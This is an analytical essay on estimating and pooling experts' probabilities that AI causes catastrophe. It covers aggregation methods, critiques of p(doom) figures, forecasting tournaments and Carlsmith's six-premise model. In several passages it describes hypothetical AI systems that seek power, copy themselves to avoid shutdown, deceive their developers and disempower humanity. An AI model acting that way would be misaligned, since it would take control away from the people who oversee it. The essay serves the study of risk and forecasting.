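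The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have looked at much the same evidence and differ because each weighs it with some error. It treats every tenfold change in the odds as equally large, so an expert whose odds are ten times too high cancels out one whose odds are ten times too low. If a new finding doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds also double, as they should. The method's weakness is its sensitivity to extreme answers. A single answer of 0 per cent makes the result 0 whatever the other experts say, unless someone answers 100 per cent, in which case the result is undefined. In a survey of a thousand people a few will type 0, and the analyst then has to replace those answers with some small number. The third row of the table shows that the choice of number affects the result.

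The median is best for describing what a typical respondent thinks. Joke answers and misplaced decimal points have little effect on it, which helps in a survey emailed to 20,000 addresses. But the median of 5 would not change if the two highest experts became certain of catastrophe, so it is a poor guide to whether a high figure has serious support.

In AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers from December 2024, the pooled mean estimate of the risk was 18.2 per cent, the median for the general question was 10 per cent, and 26 per cent of respondents gave at least 25 per cent. If the 49 per cent who answered below 10 per cent averaged 3 per cent, and the 25 per cent who answered between 10 and 25 per cent averaged 14 per cent, the remaining respondents would have to average about 51 per cent to bring the mean up to 18.2. Their answers would account for nearly three quarters of the mean. On those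 assumptions, the mean mostly reflects how worried the most worried quarter are, but reporting only the median would leave out that a quarter of researchers may think the odds are about even.

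## How far the experts' numbers can be trusted

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They made this case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, and reissued it in October 2026, when such figures were in the news again. They object to using these estimates to justify policies that burden people, such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download. They argue that a government owes the public a reason for such burdens, and that an expert's estimate of 10 per cent is a reason only if the expert can explain where it came from. They don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty or dismiss forecasting, and in the new preface they mention that Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting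 Research Institute's expert panel.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count past cases, derive the figure from a theory, or point to her own record of accurate forecasts. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

### Counting past cases

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking up how many similar drivers, called the reference class, have crashed. Somebody has to decide who counts as similar, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock's example is Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which a forecaster could have treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial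 revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anybody will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

An estimate based on past cases depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb, estimates the chance of something that happened in k of n past cases as (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Suppose a sceptic regards AI as one more powerful technology and lists 98 earlier ones, none of which killed everybody. Her estimate is 1 ÷ 100, or 1 per cent. If she divides technologies more finely and lists 998, it falls to 0.1 per cent. Suppose a worried colleague instead regards AI as the arrival of a more intelligent species. He lists ten occasions when humans reached a new land, finds that most of the large mammals died out on eight of them, and gets 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent.

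The counts are invented, but people do reason in both ways. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found sceptics who started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and worried experts who started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. More counting won't settle which comparison is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is sound here, but it undermines the sceptic's 0.1 per cent as much as her colleague's 75 per cent.

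### Deriving the figure from a theory

Asteroids are the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as they get bigger. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, these estimates give a probability for a catastrophe that nobody has observed. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it is irrelevant to whether people could control such a system.

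A reader commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology pointed out another difference. An asteroid estimate can leave out human action and give the risk if nobody does anything, but an AI estimate that did the same would be zero, because there would be no AI. It also isn't realistic to assume that companies would keep building stronger systems without doing any safety work, since customers want products that do as they are told. Probabilities can still be useful if researchers ask for them under different stated policies, as the Delphi study did with business as usual and pragmatic precautions, so the reader goes too far in concluding that they are entirely useless here. But a government choosing between policies needs the difference between those two figures, which a single p(doom) doesn't provide.

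### Trusting the forecaster

The remaining reason to trust a forecast would be the forecaster's record. Such a record would have been useful in the 2022 tournament, where participants disagreed widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. A quarter of the superforecasters gave more than 1 per cent, and another quarter gave practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation anyone might engage in, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold and wipes out humanity by accident. If some participants had demonstrably better judgement about rare disasters, it would make sense to listen to them.

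Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, with different lists of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event, so F is the better forecaster. One way to see how long his advantage takes to show is to give both a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

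1. G errs only on events with a true probability below her floor of 0.01, which is one event in a hundred, and she loses little on each. Averaged over all events, her loss is about 0.01² ÷ 4, or 0.000025 per forecast.
2. Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a standard error of about √(0.1 ÷ N).
3. For that error to shrink to 0.000025, N must be 0.1 ÷ 0.000025², or 160 million.

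They say it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell F from G, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. They conclude that no test can detect that a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks (the risks of very rare events).

The calculation is sound, but the set-up makes the task much harder than it has to be, because F and G answer different questions and nearly all of them concern ordinary events. Suppose instead that G forecasts 300 unrelated events, each with a true chance of one in a million, and gives each a probability of 1 per cent. She expects about three to happen, and almost certainly none will. If her figures were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a few hundred suitable questions would reveal a gross overestimate. But nobody can find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so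 the problem of reference classes applies to the forecaster's record too. She might be superb at forecasting lightning strikes and dam failures, and it would still be unclear whether she knew anything about superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among those who work on AI safety a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. These suspicions are reasonable, but their argument that scoring rules push estimates up is less convincing. They argue that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero to something that then happens, so if she is unsure she should report the higher end of her range. But as they say in a footnote, such a rule rewards her for reporting the mean. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the risk is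 one in a million, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. The mean is then about 1 per cent. That is far above the figure she thinks most likely, but it isn't inflated, because it is the probability of the event given everything she believes.

They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political view, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

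### What disregarding the numbers would involve

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. But that is also a forecast about extinction by AI, and they have no past cases, theory or record to support it either. A reader of AI as Normal Technology raised this objection, asking how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the estimates are so unreliable. The reader also suggested that policies should do good if the risk is high. Another reader replied that restrictions could have enormous downsides of their own. Both points seem right, and neither supports acting as though the risk were known to be small.

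Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, has the same problem. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is probably closer to the truth, but it is hard to see how she can judge which estimate is closer if we are clueless.

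Forecasters who defend the numbers also point out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers make those claims easier to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Experts were bewildered, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower. They think the episode shows that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But people noticed the misunderstanding only because Khan gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, her listeners would have assumed she used the word as they did.

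People who give numbers can also say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a worried researcher gives extinction a 10 per cent chance, and gives an 80 per cent chance to an earlier cyberattack that uses AI to shut down a national power grid. If the attack happens, her figure for extinction can rise to 12.5 per cent at most (0.10 ÷ 0.80), because she already largely expected the attack. A sceptic who put extinction at one in a million and the attack at 1 per cent could find his extinction figure multiplied by as much as a hundred. If he leaves it unchanged, others can ask him why. This is a good reason to collect forecasts, though it doesn't make any of the starting figures right.

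### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, which are the best evidence so far on whose judgement to trust. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

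| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than AI made, and the superforecasters were further off. On each question, the experts assigned the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores at once. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, would therefore overstate the evidence. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1, so someone who had trusted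 both groups equally should now be about 75 per cent in favour of the experts. This evidence is useful, but it concerns the speed of AI progress rather than its danger.

The questions on climate technology suggest that the experts may not have had any special insight. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

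Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over that of individual participants, though even the median was no more accurate than predicting that the trend would continue.

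The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about humanity's future, and found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Track records therefore can't settle the argument over p(doom) until at least 2030, when the next large group of questions resolves. Even then, it won't be obvious that accuracy over eight years carries over to eighty. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

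The underestimates have continued since. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists as a recent failure the 5 per cent chance that top forecasters gave, in the summer of 2026, to AI solving such a problem that year. Some experts attribute these underestimates to bad luck. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so four years of misses may amount to one miss. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from how often something happened in the past and adjusting a little, works badly in this field.

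If the second group is right, superforecasters' low estimates of extinction deserve less trust than their record in politics would suggest, since those estimates rest on the same method. How much higher the estimates should be depends on why they were low. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress should raise their estimates if they agree with LEAP's experts that rapid progress makes a global catastrophe much more likely, but they have less reason to if they doubt that even very capable AI would turn on people.

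### Why discussion settles so little

The sceptics and the worried may disagree only because they don't know each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by recruiting 22 people who strongly disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven worried participants were all domain experts. They were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. For eight weeks, all 22 read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

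Rosenberg and colleagues report that at the start of their project, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Many participants who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

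Different expectations about the next few years don't explain the disagreement either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' own estimates implied that resolving one of the top cruxes would close the gap by only about 5 per cent, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. Economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, though often debated, weren't strong cruxes.

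Part of the reason is that a very low estimate can triple and still change little in absolute terms. A sceptic who goes from 0.12 to 0.36 per cent after a frightening discovery narrows her gap with the worried by only about a quarter of a percentage point. To reach 20 per cent, she would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and finding such evidence by 2030 would be extraordinary. The worried have more room to move, and they said they would be less worried if years went by without dangerous abilities appearing.

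The two groups were surprisingly close over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median worried participant 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried participants 40 per cent, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. But the worried participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events much sooner, in around 2045, compared with around 2450 for the sceptics. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond, all of which are hard to test in advance. Another source of disagreement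 was how far participants trusted long theoretical arguments, since the sceptics mostly didn't and wanted demonstrations.

The superforecasters in the tournament did badly on AI, which gives reason to doubt that the sceptics' forecasting skill extends to it. Their failure to be persuaded is therefore weaker evidence than one reader of the study suggested. The reader wrote that if a complicated argument fails to move intelligent people chosen for their good predictions, that is a powerful sign that the argument isn't good enough. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, which made agreement unlikely from the start. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds, and this may be a better clue to why they kept disagreeing. The study doesn't show whether it reflects sensible respect for colleagues' judgement or loyalty to a group.

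Among AI researchers generally, unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 replies. He found two clusters of opinion. People in one regard AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that it will have no goals of its own and that we can always turn it off. People in the other regard it as an agent that will come to seek control and preserve itself. The two clusters differ in how well their members know the literature on AI safety. Of all the respondents, 63 per cent knew nothing about instrumental convergence beyond, at most, the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to stay switched on and gain resources, and much of the case for worrying rests on it. (Field's abstract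 has only 21 per cent having even heard of it, which doesn't fit with the other 37 per cent knowing at least a little.)

The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field infers that explaining the concepts would help. He may be right, but people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Only about ten of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the contrast between them and everybody else rests on very few people. The sceptics in the 2023 project remained unconvinced after spending 80 hours on the subject, which suggests that reading alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Field's respondents were also less divided than the clusters suggest, since over three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

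Even if the experts all agreed, much would remain uncertain. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the questions they put to the LEAP panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer.

### Weighting experts by what they get right

Most surveys count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method, widely used in engineering and environmental risk, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these "seed" questions, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three figures that she thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. These figures divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent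 of the true values.

Suppose three experts each answer 20 seed questions. The true values fall into Ann's four bands 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, as they should. They fall into Bob's 5, 5, 5 and 5 times, so half lie outside the ranges he was 90 per cent sure would contain them. They fall into Carol's 2, 8, 8 and 2 times. The method gives each expert a calibration score, which is the probability that an expert whose stated percentages were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. Ann scores 1, Carol about 0.62, and Bob about 0.0001.

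An expert can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide limits, so Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher when the limits are narrow. If Ann's information score is 0.5 and Carol's is 1.5, their products are 0.5 and 0.93, which gives Ann 35 per cent of the weight and Carol 65 per cent. Bob gets no weight because his calibration score is below the cut-off. Suppose Ann puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, Bob at 60 per cent and Carol at 10 per cent. The ordinary average is about 24 per cent, while Cooke's method gives 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 10, or about 7 per cent.

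For AI risk, the seed questions would have to be numerical, resolve soon and relate to the danger. Losses from cybercrime would qualify. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert expects losses reported to the FBI for 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Benchmark scores and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete unaided are other candidates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find questions more systematically. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, looking for questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk, and came up with 75. Many questions of this kind ask whether something will happen, so an analyst would have to turn them into quantities or score them in another way.

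In the tournament, accuracy on near-term questions hardly correlated with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably have barely changed the combined estimate. Cooke's method would still help screen out people like Bob, who are sure of things they don't know, but it can't show that an expert who understands cybercrime or benchmarks also understands extinction.

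### Small disasters as evidence about large ones

Tetlock is one of the people behind the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project whose figures for 2030 and 2050 Harford reports. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of 10 per cent of the world's population. People can score the forecasts for the smallest disasters within a few years. For the largest, the forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 8.5 per cent from any cause and less than 5 per cent from AI.

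AI forecasters have become good at ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and that an analysis in July put AI systems level with superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with a company that builds such systems, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and says the systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability. Astral Codex Ten also reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as humans have. Telling them to reason like someone who expects rapid progress doesn't help, because they raise all their AI estimates without working out what would follow. The Outlook's low figures may therefore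 contain the same error as the superforecasters' in 2022.

Watching for smaller disasters could help a lot in judging which forecasters to trust. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will cause a disaster with a thousand deaths by 2031, and a calm one gives 10 per cent. If the disaster happens, the result favours the worried forecaster by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the calm one by 0.9 to 0.4, or more than 2 to 1. Either way, an onlooker learns far more in five years than from humanity's survival alone.

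Smaller disasters can help settle the disagreement about extinction only if experts and superforecasters also disagree about how likely those disasters are, and it seems that they don't. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance by 2050 to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 per cent. Superforecasters therefore considered this smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did, although they were far less worried about extinction in the 2022 tournament. If it happens, neither group will have much reason to change its view, because both will have expected it.

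Small disasters are also a weak guide to large ones. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, takes its example from terrorism, for which there are far better data. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law, in which attacks ten times as deadly are rarer by a constant factor. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a probability of extinction by terrorism of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking that number seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent, which sets how quickly attacks become rarer as deaths increase, varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and a difference of 1.5 over seven orders of magnitude changes the result by a factor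 of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and the deaths it has caused involve today's systems, while the feared catastrophe would come from systems that don't exist yet. Small and large disasters may also have different causes. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, but a power cut caused by a faulty system is little evidence of whether a superintelligent one would try to take over. A small disaster could even make a large one less likely, and some of the panel's forecasters expect warning events to lead to protective rules before anything kills 10 per cent of humanity.

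Better test cases would be small incidents with causes similar to those of the catastrophe people fear. For example, a system might copy itself to another computer to avoid being shut down, or deceive its developers to gain power, without hurting anyone. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among the things most likely to change their minds, so such an incident would be better evidence about extinction than a much deadlier accident at a power station.

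## Breaking the question into steps

If a survey respondent says only that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, other people can't check her reasoning. If she lists the events that would have to happen and gives each one a probability, they can find the step they disagree with and work out what their own view implies. The probabilities are still judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that no past cases or theory support them applies to each step as much as to the total. But people can argue more usefully about whether companies will want AI systems that make long-term plans than about the overall probability of catastrophe.

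### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known model of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. He considers only the danger that people lose control of AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. They appear in the table as "powerful planning systems". Carlsmith breaks the claim that such a catastrophe will happen by 2070 into six premises, and the probability of each assumes that the premises above it are true.

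| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise alone is 10 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build powerful planning systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
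| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | **5.1%** | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent. He gives hard alignment (premise 3) only 40 per cent because a company needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one, and he expects tests to expose many problems before anyone deploys it. He expects smaller accidents to come before the trillion-dollar one and put people on their guard, but he also expects the least careful developers to go ahead anyway and the others to feel pressure to follow. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six hurricanes like Katrina, so he thinks the world could still regain control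 at that point.

Changing any single premise has little effect on the result, as the last column shows, but small changes in the same direction add up. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises by ten percentage points each gives 12.0 per cent, and lowering them by the same amount gives 1.8 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, his results ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He reports that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

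In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. His note on the change gives only the new total, but small increases in the individual probabilities would be enough to produce it. Multiplying each of the first five by 1.15, to roughly 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, gives 10.3 per cent. A reader who is certain that people will be both able and eager to build such systems can set the first two probabilities to 100 per cent and leave the others unchanged, which gives 9.9 per cent.

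The model is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, and Nate Soares filled in his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful planning systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
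| The dangerous ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| **Result** | **5%** | **77%** |

If Soares accepted Carlsmith's 65 per cent for the top row, his final estimate would still be 59 per cent. They therefore disagree much less about how soon the technology will arrive than about what happens afterwards. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage will very soon be able to kill everyone, which leaves little time for a warning. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith expects developers to spend years working with increasingly capable systems and learning from their failures. He points out that much smaller accidents, such as Three Mile Island, were enough to turn countries against nuclear power. Neither the coronavirus nor Three Mile Island is a very close comparison for a warning from AI.

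### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares also thinks the format of the argument lowered Carlsmith's estimate. He argues that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50 per cent, so the answer depends mostly on how many steps they list. Three steps at 50 per cent give 12.5 per cent, and six give about 1.6 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two.

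Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his definition, which adds that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and that they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an article by the American forecaster Nate Silver about the six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

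Somebody whose beliefs are consistent gets the same answer however many steps she divides the argument into, so the size of the bias can be tested. Soares tried it on himself. With the six-premise version he chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which comes to 69, eight points lower than with three premises, even though he was on the lookout for the effect. The bias therefore seems to be real, but eight points is a small part of the distance between 77 and 5. Carlsmith gets 5 per cent with three premises as well as with six. (That is weaker evidence than it looks, because he deliberately made the two versions agree.)

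Carlsmith mainly replies that some claims do require several things to go wrong. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and that lightning will then strike you while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. On his view, a good argument has as many steps as there are separate uncertainties. He thinks his own argument needs at least three, because people can reasonably doubt that the technology will arrive, that alignment will be hard, and that humanity will fail to cope. He adds that shortening an argument can hide how much it assumes. The AI Impacts survey shows how this might happen, since its respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from one specific cause than to extinction from AI in general.

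Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, responds to the suspicion that people add stages to make an idea look silly. He had used a multi-stage model to decide whether to pay for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. He wanted cryonics to work, and he set the probability at which he would sign up before building the model, but his estimate fell below that threshold. He defends the method because it makes people think through what has to go right, which they tend not to do when they plan.

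Soares's best response is to apply the same method to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Somebody who gives these 50, 75 and 60 per cent gets a 22.5 per cent chance of survival, and her numbers look just as moderate as Carlsmith's. Carlsmith objects that survival doesn't strictly require all three. If humanity is sure to survive when all three hold, and has a 30 per cent chance when at least one is missing, the total roughly doubles to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46 per cent.

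Anyone who builds a model should estimate both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of survival, each from its own list of steps. If the first estimate is 5 per cent and the second is 22.5 per cent, they add up to 27.5 per cent instead of 100, so at least one of the lists is wrong.

Listing ways for humanity to survive can lead to the same problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four in *AI Survival Stories*. Science might hit a barrier that keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AI systems might have goals that lead them to leave us alone, or we might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is again a product of probabilities. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6 per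 cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the risk is about 41 per cent.

Harms criticises a recent estimate of this type by Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, who sees five ways out:

1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10 per cent).
2. Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them (70 per cent).
3. If it isn't, better methods work (70 per cent).
4. If those fail too, a near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60 per cent).
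5. If nobody shuts them down, they still can't defeat humanity (20 per cent).

The chance that all five ways out fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog denies committing the multiple stage fallacy, since each of his figures assumes that the earlier ways out have failed. Harms doubts that he has adjusted them enough. The third figure looks especially vulnerable, because the failure of ordinary training suggests that alignment is hard, which makes better methods less likely to work than they seemed beforehand. Lowering the chance that they work from 70 per cent to 40 per cent doubles the final risk to 5.2 per cent.

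### Steps that rise and fall together

A numerical example shows how much this kind of connection matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the evidence suggests that each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the three probabilities are unrelated, there are eight equally likely combinations.

| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe in each |
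|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5 per cent, but in half the combinations it is below 1 per cent, because a single low probability makes the whole product low. No other step can make up for it, since even a step that is certain only multiplies the product by one.

Somebody who has to decide now without knowing which combination is true should use the average risk, even if she probably lives in a safe world. Across eight worlds, one for each combination, the risks in the table add up to 100 per cent, so she should expect one catastrophe among them. She cannot tell which world is hers, so for her the probability of catastrophe is one in eight. The geometric mean of the eight risks is only 2.7 per cent. Whatever merits such measures have for summarising several experts' estimates, using this one here would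 lead her to prepare for less than a quarter of the danger.

The spread matters when she can find out more before deciding. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 5 per cent. The average risk is 12.5 per cent, so she should take it. If research could first show her which combination is true, she could skip the precaution half the time and take far stronger measures in the one case where the risk is 73 per cent.

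Now suppose the probabilities of the three steps are linked, so that all are 90 per cent or all are 10 per cent. The risk is then either 72.9 or 0.1 per cent. The average is 36.5 per cent, nearly three times as high as before, even though each step still has an average probability of 50 per cent.

Yudkowsky's complaint about updating is based on this difference. The chance that the first step happens is 50 per cent. If it does happen, the odds are 9 to 1 that the high figure is right, which raises the chance of the next step to 82 per cent. If that happens as well, the chance of the last step is 89 per cent. Multiplying the three gives 36.5 per cent. A forecaster who writes down 50 per cent for every step, because each seemed uncertain at first, gets 12.5 per cent without noticing the mistake. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that Trump was very likely to get through all of Silver's stages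 if he got through the first three.

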